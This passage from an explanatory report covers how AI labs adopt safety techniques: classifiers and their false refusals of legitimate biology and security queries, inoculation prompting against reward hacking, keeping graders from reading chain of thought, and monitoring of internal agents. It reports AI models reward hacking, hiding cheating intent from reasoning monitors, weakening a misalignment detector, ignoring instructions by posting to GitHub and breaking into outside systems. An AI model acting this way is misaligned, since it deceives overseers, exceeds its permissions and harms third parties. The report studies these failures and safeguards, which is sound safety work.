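Mrinank Sharma is the closest to a champion in both papers. He helped define the project, supervised its later stages, and wrote most of the second paper. Ethan Perez supervised the early work. Leike and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic cofounder, gave high-level guidance in 2026, so the project had support near the top of the company. No source describes a fight over resources or an executive who needed persuading. The written policy may have made such a fight less likely, because it had already committed the company to solving the problem.

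The contributor lists also show the technique moving from research into engineering. For the 2025 paper, Raj Agarwal, Rob Gilson and Alex Silverstein built the streaming output classifiers, with support from two colleagues. The 2026 paper credits those three and 11 others with infrastructure for the probes and classifiers, and Austin Cohen with monitoring the classifiers on real traffic. Jerry Wei, who had co-led classifier training in 2025, led the work on the new classifiers, and Hoagy Cunningham led the work on probes. Several people therefore worked on the technique from prototype to production, which reduced the risk that it would get lost in a handover.

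### Complaints about false refusals

A refusal rate of 0.05% means one query in 2,000, but the refusals are not spread evenly across users. Most people never ask Claude about pathogens, while a biologist may do so all day. The average over all traffic is therefore a poor measure of how often the classifiers refuse the users they affect most.

The problem became much more visible in 2026, when Anthropic released a more capable model, Fable 5. Anthropic explained in August that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. Blocked queries went to a less capable model. The company knew this would frustrate users with legitimate biology questions, but the restriction let everyone else use Fable 5 in the meantime. The classifiers' scope, which Anthropic had narrowed for Opus 4, was very broad again, this time by choice.

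An outside test from June, published under the name seconds0, shows how broadly the classifier blocks. Of 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions put to Fable 5, the classifier blocked 43, or 36%. It blocked every high-school biology question and 73% of the virology questions, but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered all 120. The test is small and unreviewed, and Anthropic can change the classifier at any time, but the pattern matches the company's own description.

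Anthropic has since reduced false refusals in other areas. In July, the company claimed that the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 would trigger 85% less often, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. The context suggests that this refers to cybersecurity, not biology. On one benchmark, the share of tasks that set off a classifier fell from 42% to 5%. Not every unnecessary refusal comes from a classifier. Anthropic's June system card for Sonnet 5 reports that the model itself refuses more legitimate cybersecurity requests than its predecessor in some coding tests.

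According to the September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at cyberattacks, and the classifiers will keep blocking some harmless requests while the company works on their accuracy. They block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. The redesign had made the classifiers efficient enough to run on everything, so Anthropic had to decide for each model how many legitimate users it was willing to turn away.

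## Inoculation prompting at Anthropic

Inoculation prompting is a training technique in which developers tell a model that it is allowed to do something they do not want, so that it does not learn to misbehave more broadly. Two groups of researchers published it in October 2025, and in November Anthropic reported testing it in its own production training. The technique required only a change to the wording of training prompts, whereas Constitutional Classifiers needed a substantial redesign before Anthropic could deploy them widely.

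### How cheating spreads

A grader does not always reward what the developers wanted. If a task asks for a function that sorts any list but the grader tries only one list, a model can earn the reward with a function that returns the right answer for that list and fails on every other. Researchers call this reward hacking. A lab trains on many environments (tasks paired with graders) and is unlikely to find every loophole.

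Reward hacking is a nuisance when it gives a customer broken code, but a discovery by Jan Betley and colleagues in 2025 raised a larger worry. They trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley's group named this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes one interpretation, in which the narrow training gives the model a generally bad persona that leads it to misbehave in all sorts of situations.

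Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (MacDiarmid et al.), found a similar spread in the company's own reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder, a model that had learned to cheat also wrote a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid detection.

The researchers compared several remedies. After further training on human feedback, the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in programming. Blocking every reward hack was technically difficult. Strict instructions not to hack made models more likely to sabotage and lie. The researchers then changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to say that reward hacking was allowed. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this substantially reduced emergent misalignment.

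A likely explanation is that rewarding a model for cheating against instructions teaches it to disobey. When the instructions permit cheating, the model is still following them, so the same reward does less to encourage misbehavior elsewhere.

### Asking for the behavior to prevent it

The two October papers studied the idea in simpler conditions. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. Without any intervention, the model learned to do both. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. A prompt about capitals had the reverse effect.

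Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting* (the papers share a main title), tested the method on reward hacking. They trained a small model, Qwen-2-7B, on programming solutions that passed one visible test by hard-coding the answer, then checked its later work against two hidden tests as well. The training prompts asked for code that would work only on the visible test. With two of the four prompts they tried, the model wrote more correct solutions after training than before, even though every training example was a cheat. The researchers think it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the bad examples. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in C#, worked much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

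The penalty used in training suggests why this works. For each example, it is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to the answer in the training data. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives a hard-coded answer a probability of 1% under an ordinary prompt. The penalty is 4.6, and training changes the model a lot to reduce it. If a prompt that requests hard-coding raises the probability to 90%, the penalty is only 0.1, and training changes the model little.

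The evidence broadly fits this account. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate prompt brought out the unwanted behavior before training and how well it prevented the behavior afterwards. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings. In a fifth, the method of choosing prompts failed, probably because the untrained model did not follow instructions. Wording also mattered in ways that are hard to predict. In an experiment on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

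Both groups used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of examples. Neither tested reinforcement learning, in which the model produces the answers itself. A third group, led by Ariana Azarbal, applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning at about the same time.

### Why it moved quickly

Anthropic's study came about a month after the October papers, but the true interval may have been longer, since the company could have been testing the idea before anyone published it. Dubiński and colleagues, citing the study, write that Anthropic has "used inoculation prompting as part of production" reinforcement learning. They are outsiders who had to presume which type of algorithm the company uses. If they are right, the technique is past the adoption decision, but we would need to know how much of Anthropic's training uses it before calling it routine.

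Reward hacking was already on Anthropic's agenda. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, lists it among the risks the company had evaluated. Anthropic's researchers had also studied its causes. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that training on text that merely discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack could make a model reward hack more or less often.

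The people who used the technique at Anthropic only partly invented it. Wichers and colleagues worked within the Anthropic Fellows Program, but only two of the 11 authors, Fabien Roger and Samuel Marks, are listed as Anthropic staff. Tan's group, based mainly at the Center on Long-Term Risk and University College London, had the same idea independently, and Wichers and colleagues credit it with the name. An earlier version came from Betley's group, which found no broad misalignment when the users in its training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Anthropic took the technique from small experiments to production training.

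Marks, who had defended sparse autoencoders after Google DeepMind's negative results, comes closest to being a champion. He advised Wichers's project, co-wrote the study of documents about reward hacking, and gave Tan's group feedback. These roles show that he knew the work well, but not that he had to persuade anyone.

The change was small. Wichers and colleagues say that the method requires "only prompt modifications". Tan and colleagues add that it needs no extra data, no new training objective and no access to the model's internals.

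Judging from how the technique works, probably no other team had to reorganize. The staff who run reinforcement learning have to accept the new prompts, and their own training runs benefit. Customers never see the prompts, and pretraining and infrastructure teams have nothing to build. The classifiers, by contrast, needed new procedures for security, customer vetting and repairs.

This case therefore supports the claim that labs quickly adopt techniques that need little reorganization, though that alone is not enough. OpenAI's text watermark also took little compute to run, but OpenAI held it back because it worried about losing customers. That worry did not apply to inoculation prompting, which gave customers nothing to notice or object to.

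### Triggers left in the model

The main objection is that inoculation may hide misalignment instead of preventing it. A model that learns to misbehave only when a prompt permits it may do so again when given a similar prompt. Tan and colleagues had noticed that the system prompt "You write insecure code" still brought out broad misalignment in models they had inoculated.

In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. When asked their name in the format of those questions, models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no prompt at test time, four of the ten never called themselves Hitler and three did so in at most 1% of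 answers.

When the researchers restored the training prompt, the inoculated models called themselves Hitler nearly every time. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also triggered the behavior at substantial rates, and "When roleplaying, be funny!" triggered it in 0% to 90% of answers, depending on the training run. The effect was weaker on general questions. Models without inoculation gave misaligned answers 11% of the time, while inoculated models did so 6% of the time, or 13% with the training prompt restored. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the Hitler persona completely unless the test prompt closely resembled it.

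Customers write their own system prompts, which creates a risk for a lab. A programmer who tells a model that only passing the tests matters could come close to an inoculation prompt without knowing that one exists.

Anthropic's training is probably less exposed than these experiments suggest, because its models learn from their own answers and reason before answering. To test the effect of learning from its own answers, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on them. When given the exact prompt again, the model gave misaligned answers to about 12% of general questions, compared with about 22% after training on another model's answers. Prompts with similar or opposite meanings had no effect. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. In other tests, including written reasoning reduced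 the problem but did not eliminate it. All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so the size of the effect in real reinforcement learning is uncertain. Dubiński and colleagues still think inoculation could be useful, provided developers know that a model can pass standard tests and still have hidden triggers.

Other researchers are trying to remove the triggers. *Don't Inoculate Everything*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, attributes them to attaching the same prompt to every training example, which leaves the limits of the permission unclear. This can also teach the model to show a wanted skill only when the prompt is present. The paper proposes not inoculating all the data in the same way. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a second round of training, which teaches the inoculated model to give the same answers with the inoculation prompt as it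 gives without it.

Moving inoculation to an earlier phase of training does not solve the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models that learn that an invented token marks a quarantined environment. Every test prompt containing the token made the model more misaligned, and prompts that negated the inoculation prompt often still triggered the behavior.

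The technique has other limits. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave when someone asked it to. They suggest adding examples in which the model refuses harmful requests. Longer training also seemed to weaken the protection in some settings. Developers must know which behavior to name in the prompt, so the method protects less against misbehavior that nobody has anticipated.

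Inoculation also leaves the faulty reward in place. Wichers and colleagues accept this because they wanted a method for cases where better graders would be too expensive or impossible to build. That is reasonable for a lab that cannot inspect all its environments, but inoculation gives the lab less reason to repair the ones it can inspect.

### Reward hacking in 2026

Claude models still cheated in 2026. *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often the model cheated on programming problems that have no legitimate solution. It cheated on 37.5% of them with no special instruction and on 20% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% and 37.5%, respectively. Anthropic changed several parts of its training between the two models, so these results don't show which change reduced the cheating.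 Anthropic attributes better alignment since Claude Opus 4.5 to new safety training methods and to improvements in its data, environments and rewards.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reviews three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, which had its own incident, both named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem.

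Anthropic also studied a deliberately misaligned model. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the model was more willing than production models to escape test environments and attack infrastructure, yet it could look largely normal on broad safety tests. Similarly, the model in the November 2025 study had behaved well in chat and badly in programming. But Anthropic cautioned that reward hacking was not a confirmed cause of the real incidents, so those incidents do not show whether inoculation prompting failed.

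Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and that reducing reward hacking "becomes harder as models advance". It added tests for the behavior, including a hacking exercise that has no solution within the permitted scope, and renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misbehavior. Fixing or removing environments is slower than adding a prompt, because staff have to find each faulty one and either repair it or give up the training it provides.

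## Keeping graders away from the chain of thought at OpenAI and Anthropic

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to keep that text away from the graders that score the model during reinforcement learning, and senior researchers at both companies have publicly supported the reasons for doing so. The rule is easy to state, but both companies accidentally broke it in models they released. In Rogers's terms, they had difficulty at the clarifying stage, when a decision reaches the staff who must carry it out.

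### Two ways to raise a score

Reinforcement learning makes everything the model wrote on a high-scoring attempt, including its reasoning, more likely next time. If the grader sees only the final answer, training mainly favors reasoning that helps the model reach a good answer. If the grader also sees the reasoning, the model can score higher by writing reasoning that looks better.

Suppose that honest work on a hard programming task passes the tests 30% of the time and cheating always passes (these figures are invented). The developers then add a grader that reads the model's reasoning and gives a score of zero to any attempt in which the model admits to cheating.

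| What the model does | Average reward if the grader sees only the answer | Average reward if the grader also reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes that it is cheating | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats and does not mention it | 1 | 1 |

When training rewards cheating but graders don't see the chain of thought, a model gains nothing by leaving its plan out of the reasoning, so developers who read the reasoning can find the loophole and close it. If graders penalize cheating that appears in the reasoning, training still rewards cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention. The model can learn to leave out its plan without deciding to deceive anyone, because training makes higher-scoring text more common.

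OpenAI published an experiment in March 2025 on training against the chain of thought. Its reasoning models often wrote plainly that they meant to cheat, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and a second language model could flag this by reading their reasoning. The researchers then added that monitor's judgment to the reward. A small amount of this training produced more capable and better-behaved agents. With too much, the agents still cheated at a significant rate, but their reasoning no longer revealed the intent.

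The researchers also found it hard to tell when the reasoning had stopped being informative. They suggested that labs might have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up the benefits of training on the reasoning to keep it useful as evidence. The early improvement makes this harder, since a team that grades the reasoning briefly may see only the gain.

### Advice from 41 researchers

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), written by researchers from competing labs and several outside organizations, argues for protecting readable reasoning. It gives two reasons why the reasoning can be informative. On hard tasks, a model may need to write down intermediate steps to complete the task. On easier tasks, it may still tend to write them down, which is useful to a monitor but less dependable.

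The paper has 41 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who signed as individuals. They describe the opportunity to monitor chains of thought as fragile and list direct grading as one of several threats to it. Rewarding shorter reasoning could remove important steps. Training that makes the final answer look good could also change the reasoning, because the same weights often produce both. If human raters see the reasoning, their preferences about it can influence a reward model that never reads it. Even without these pressures, large amounts of reinforcement learning might make the reasoning drift from ordinary English.

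This list makes the rule difficult to clarify. An engineer can check whether a grader receives the reasoning as input, but cannot easily judge whether some other change puts too much indirect pressure on the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues recommend that labs measure monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehavior), publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They do not propose a ban that would settle the unclear cases. They argue that a lab could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if supervising the reasoning made a model much safer, and they warn that an unconditional commitment might rule out better safety methods.

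### Anthropic's exposed reasoning

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had released only to selected customers. Anthropic says it does not train against the chain of thought, with two exceptions. Some supervised training data came from earlier models' transcripts, and the filters that selected it could read the reasoning. A technical error had also let reward code see the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task).

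The error affected three areas of training: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In some cases the reasoning reached preference models, which score text according to learned preferences. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic redacted some of the surrounding text to protect its intellectual property and did not explain in the published passage how staff found the error.

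Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed the model's reasoning, but two of its tests are relevant. In the first, replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance, which suggests that the useful content on such problems lies in the ordinary meaning of the words. The second, SHADE-Arena, measures whether a model can complete a secret side task without detection. Among transcripts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% in earlier models to about 3.8% in Mythos Preview. Anthropic considers this a modest but notable increase in the model's control over its reasoning, and thinks the error may plausibly have had some effect on such abilities. Neither test isolates that effect, because Mythos Preview is also much more capable than its predecessors.

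Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, criticized Anthropic's procedures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which lists three incidents. The first, with Claude Opus 4, seems to have happened because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid training on the reasoning. In the second, a separate technical error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The third was the 8% error.

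The Opus 4 incident was a clear failure at Rogers's clarifying stage, because nobody had settled whether the rule applied. By the later incidents, the company's position was clearer, but the software behaved in ways its developers had not intended. Redwood Research speculates that many teams were building training environments in parallel, that any of them could expose the reasoning by mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. If so, each team could have understood the rule and still wrongly assumed that its own code followed it.

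Redwood thinks that inspecting 100 random samples of the reward code's input would probably have caught the 8% error. If 8% of samples contain the reasoning, the chance that none of 100 random samples contains it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. But the same inspection would have had only about a 1% chance of catching an error that affected 0.01% of samples. The inspector would also have to know that visible reasoning was a problem. Redwood estimates that noticing the 8% error should have taken a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for preventing such errors should have taken a couple of person-weeks.

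These estimates come from outsiders who have not seen Anthropic's systems. Redwood Research also partly defends the company, noting that Anthropic does not rely much on readable reasoning to argue that its models are safe, and probably takes more care over the safeguards it does rely on. Anthropic writes that reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to tell whether the model is attempting harm. The low priority of this safeguard helps explain why the mistake was repeated, but it also means the safeguard can weaken before the company decides to rely on it.

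Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood believes Claude's reasoning is less revealing than that of OpenAI's models, but he doubts that these incidents were the main reason. He guesses that Claude does not distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its answers, so training on the answers also shapes the reasoning.

### OpenAI's accidental grading

Redwood had contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI, which seemed to have kept its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then built a system that automatically detects when training scores the reasoning. When OpenAI checked past training runs with it, the company found that it had made a similar mistake. Language models used as graders could read the reasoning during part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models.

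Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI used the affected grader on 1.5% of trajectories (complete records of the model's attempts) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It is unclear whether that is a share of all the model's reinforcement learning or only of one portion. The review identifies the graders' access to the reasoning as the immediate cause, but not the mistake that gave them access.

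OpenAI concluded that the grading probably did little harm, mainly because access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores and the models' monitorability score stayed about the same through the affected stages of training. The monitorability score comes from tests that Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI developed in *Monitoring Monitorability* to track how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and found no difference in this score, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

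Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The evidence rules out a large effect, but a small one could matter because frontier training runs are long.

Two graders that never see the reasoning might disagree on perhaps 3% of attempts just because their prompts differ, so OpenAI's comparison could miss an effect where access to the reasoning changed 1% of scores. The reviewer guessed that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case an effect of this size would have changed the reward on up to 1.5 billion tokens (10 trillion × 1.5% × 1%). He thinks this may be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published experiment on how quickly such training damages monitorability.

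He also described damage that the monitorability score would miss. If a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered the reward only for those, the model could learn to leave out such remarks while the rest of its reasoning stayed readable. A monitor would probably still catch the model if it tried to do something damaging, but developers would have lost an early sign that its goals were wrong. He put the chance that the grading had suppressed concerning material of this kind at roughly 3%.

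OpenAI ran further experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than any released model had, and the tested properties of the reasoning did not change much. Redwood Research found this convincing for those properties, which included how confident the reasoning sounded. But rare remarks about bad goals may respond to training at a different rate, so Redwood asked for experiments aimed at them.

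Before publishing, OpenAI showed Redwood a draft and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. The reviewer still thought the post would not persuade someone who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively. Some claims rest on information OpenAI did not share, such as how much computing power it uses for reinforcement learning, which is commercially sensitive.

### Automatic checks and a published standard

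A team that breaks this rule gets no signal that anything is wrong, because the training run still finishes, the resulting model works, and the scores may even look better. OpenAI's detector looks for the mistake directly, so it does not depend on every engineer remembering the rule and implementing it correctly.

Redwood Research had proposed one such check. Staff sample some attempts, alter only the reasoning, and run the grader again. If the score changes by more than the grader's normal variation, the grader is reading the reasoning. The check works on code written by any team, and the inspector does not need to understand how the environment is built.

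In late September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines state that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If OpenAI implements this as a restriction on access, engineers will not have to decide case by case whether a grader is exerting too much pressure.

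The same guidelines call for graders that penalize attempts to exploit the training environment. Those graders will have to judge the model's actions and answers without seeing its chain of thought, where signs of such exploits are most likely to appear. This is an example of the monitorability tax, and it makes removing faulty environments more important. OpenAI describes the guidelines as initial and expects to change them, so they are evidence that it has adopted a standard, but not that every training run meets it.

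By November OpenAI had included monitorability in its regular reviews. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and that a model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next.

Outsiders may also get a better view of OpenAI's training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, has agreed to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal an attempt to do so. Apollo will have access to selected models, relevant training data and records of changes to training. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't request redactions merely because a finding is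 unfavorable.

A detector for graders cannot protect against every cause of unreadable reasoning. Labs train new models partly on text from older ones, so a new model can inherit reasoning habits from the older models' training. Anthropic traces one such inheritance in its own models back to some that had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood Research thinks that this inheritance, and the way training on final answers affects reasoning, may well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. It therefore advises activists and company staff not to focus too heavily on the ban on grading reasoning.

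### A chief scientist as champion

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is a more senior advocate for readable reasoning than most safety techniques have had at any lab. He co-wrote the July 2025 paper, the paper on measuring monitorability, and the post *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The post calls monitorability an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy, and OpenAI released some of its tests and code with it.

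Pachocki also helped create the technology that the rule protects. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results from a project called RLSlow convinced him and a colleague that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models. He also calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination in the essay. Rogers's champion often links different parts of an organization, and Pachocki both helps lead the research that produces these models and publicly supports keeping their reasoning readable.

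Pachocki holds the title Ilya Sutskever once held, but his cause needs less from the company than Superalignment did, since keeping graders away from the reasoning mainly requires restraint. The public record does not show whether he had to overcome resistance inside OpenAI or how much of the policy he wrote. His support did not prevent the accidental grading, because a champion who persuades a company to accept a rule still cannot personally inspect every grader.

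Five Anthropic employees, including Ethan Perez and Fabien Roger, also co-wrote the July 2025 paper. No Anthropic executive has championed readable reasoning as visibly as Pachocki has, and the company relies on it less than OpenAI does.

Pachocki's position became more important in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had co-written the July 2025 paper while working elsewhere, with Korbak and Balesni as first authors. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the company lost three of the people best placed to explain why the rule exists.

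### Models that need less text

Newer model designs may make reasoning less readable even if no grader sees it. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, each token passes through a fixed stack of layers. Results can move up the stack but cannot return to the bottom until the model writes a token and reads it. As a simplified example, if each layer performs one step of reasoning, a 100-layer model can perform at most 100 steps in sequence before it writes anything, but could perform up to 100,000 by writing 1,000 tokens. Long chains of reasoning therefore have to pass through the text, though the text may omit something of interest or be hard for people to understand.

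Some researchers are developing models that avoid this limit by reasoning in activations for many more steps before producing a word. Korbak and colleagues warn that such models might not need to write down any of their thoughts. This problem differs from the grading problem because the reasoning may never appear in a form people can read, whatever the model's incentives.

The commercial pressures differ too. Keeping graders away from the reasoning gives up a modest training benefit that further training may undo anyway. Rejecting a better-performing architecture could leave a lab behind its competitors, so the decision would fall to executives who must weigh safety against the company's competitive position. The July 2025 paper suggests that labs consider whether to proceed with such designs, rather than rule them out, and explain the decision in the system card if they release the model.

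Labs could make that choice with better information if they measured the loss. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes that labs use an ordinary language model to score the reasoning's legibility and its coverage, meaning how much of the necessary reasoning it contains. The method takes little enough compute to use regularly, although legible text can still leave out a model's real intent. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability.

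In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged a decrease in monitorability and said it took this very seriously. Leaked details of changes to OpenAI's architecture raised fears that the decrease was even greater, and Pachocki responded publicly to correct misunderstandings. Changes in training could also have contributed to the decrease, so it does not show that a new architecture was the cause. OpenAI says in the system card that for a large external release it relies mainly on the model's underlying alignment, with monitoring as an additional layer of protection.

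## Monitoring of AI agents inside OpenAI

Since about October 2025, OpenAI has had a language model check the reasoning and actions of the coding agents its staff use. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser.) In July 2026, agents in a part of the company that these monitors did not cover broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. In response, OpenAI paused some of its training and extended the monitoring, which by the end of October covered nearly all work with its most capable models.

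### Coding agents first

In its 2025 experiment on cheating, OpenAI had found that one language model could catch another by reading its reasoning. By that autumn the company was applying the idea to its engineers' coding agents, and in March 2026 it described the system publicly. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that OpenAI used it across its standard internal deployments. After an agent finished a session, GPT-5.4 Thinking read its reasoning and tool use, looked for conduct that went against the user's intent or the company's rules, and sent suspicious cases to a person. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* calls this real-time monitoring, but the monitor started only after a session ended, so it could not prevent damage during that session.

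In the first five months, the monitor read tens of millions of coding sessions and raised no alerts at the highest severity level (Ellis, 2026, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*). It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, at most one per 10,000 sessions, and many of those came from deliberate tests.

OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged everything employees had reported on their own, along with other cases. That is a low bar, because employees report only what they happen to notice, and it is weak evidence that the monitor would catch an agent that is trying to hide. In November, OpenAI reported that its newest Astra model was better than the previous one at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, according to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This weakens the argument that the monitor would catch such an agent because the agent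 would have to plan its evasion in the reasoning that the monitor reads.

By March, OpenAI was well past the decision to adopt monitoring for one kind of work, coding. Its engineers used agents every day on the company's real code, so the need was obvious.

### A model withdrawn and returned

OpenAI next changed its monitoring because of a model that could work unsupervised for very long periods. In May, the company had announced that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes what happened when a limited group of employees used it. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it published its results on the public site GitHub, although it was told to post them only on the company's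 Slack. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not predicted such behavior, and the company withdrew employees' access to the model.

Most safety controls for agents check one action at a time, and block it or ask the user to approve it. Over hours or days, an agent can take a series of steps that each look acceptable but lead to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that follows the whole session as it develops. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue. The company also turned such failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks.

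OpenAI tested the new monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The company cautions that a model may not repeat its original misbehavior when a situation is replayed. After the test, OpenAI restored limited access, several weeks before the post appeared. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt people less often.

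In Rogers's terms this is redefining. The March monitor reviewed finished sessions for a human reviewer, while the new one could intervene in a running session. thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee, writing as roon, who thought it boded well for safety that the company had taken down "a well loved system" even though this hurt its own work. thezvi agreed that this was good news but thought it was bad news that it counted as good. He also warned that a company that repairs each new failure without finding the underlying problem is "sitting on a time bomb".

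### Where the monitors were not running

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 20 July, the same day it published its account of the long-running model, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents had been taking an internal cybersecurity test in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. METR, which evaluates AI models and investigated the incident, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

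On 26 August OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which includes a section on safeguard coverage in internal evaluations. The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI explains in *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* that the incident began in evaluations where OpenAI was not running monitors for misaligned behavior. This helps explain why OpenAI took about a week to learn what its agents had done, even though it had a working monitor.

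OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning. It considered these the riskiest because they can combine a capable model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. A cybersecurity test in an isolated environment presumably looked safer. But that judgment depended on the isolation, and without a monitor the company had no quick way to learn that the isolation had failed.

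Models already in public use had stronger protection. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI said in September that, based on tests it ran after the incident, its production safeguards at the time would have prevented it. This is the company's own belief, and production safeguards include more than monitors. A lab can have good reason to leave some of them out of a test, because it learns little about a model's ability to attack if the model refuses to try. But a monitor that only watches does not distort the result, so the need to measure full ability does not explain the monitor's absence.

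### The August pause

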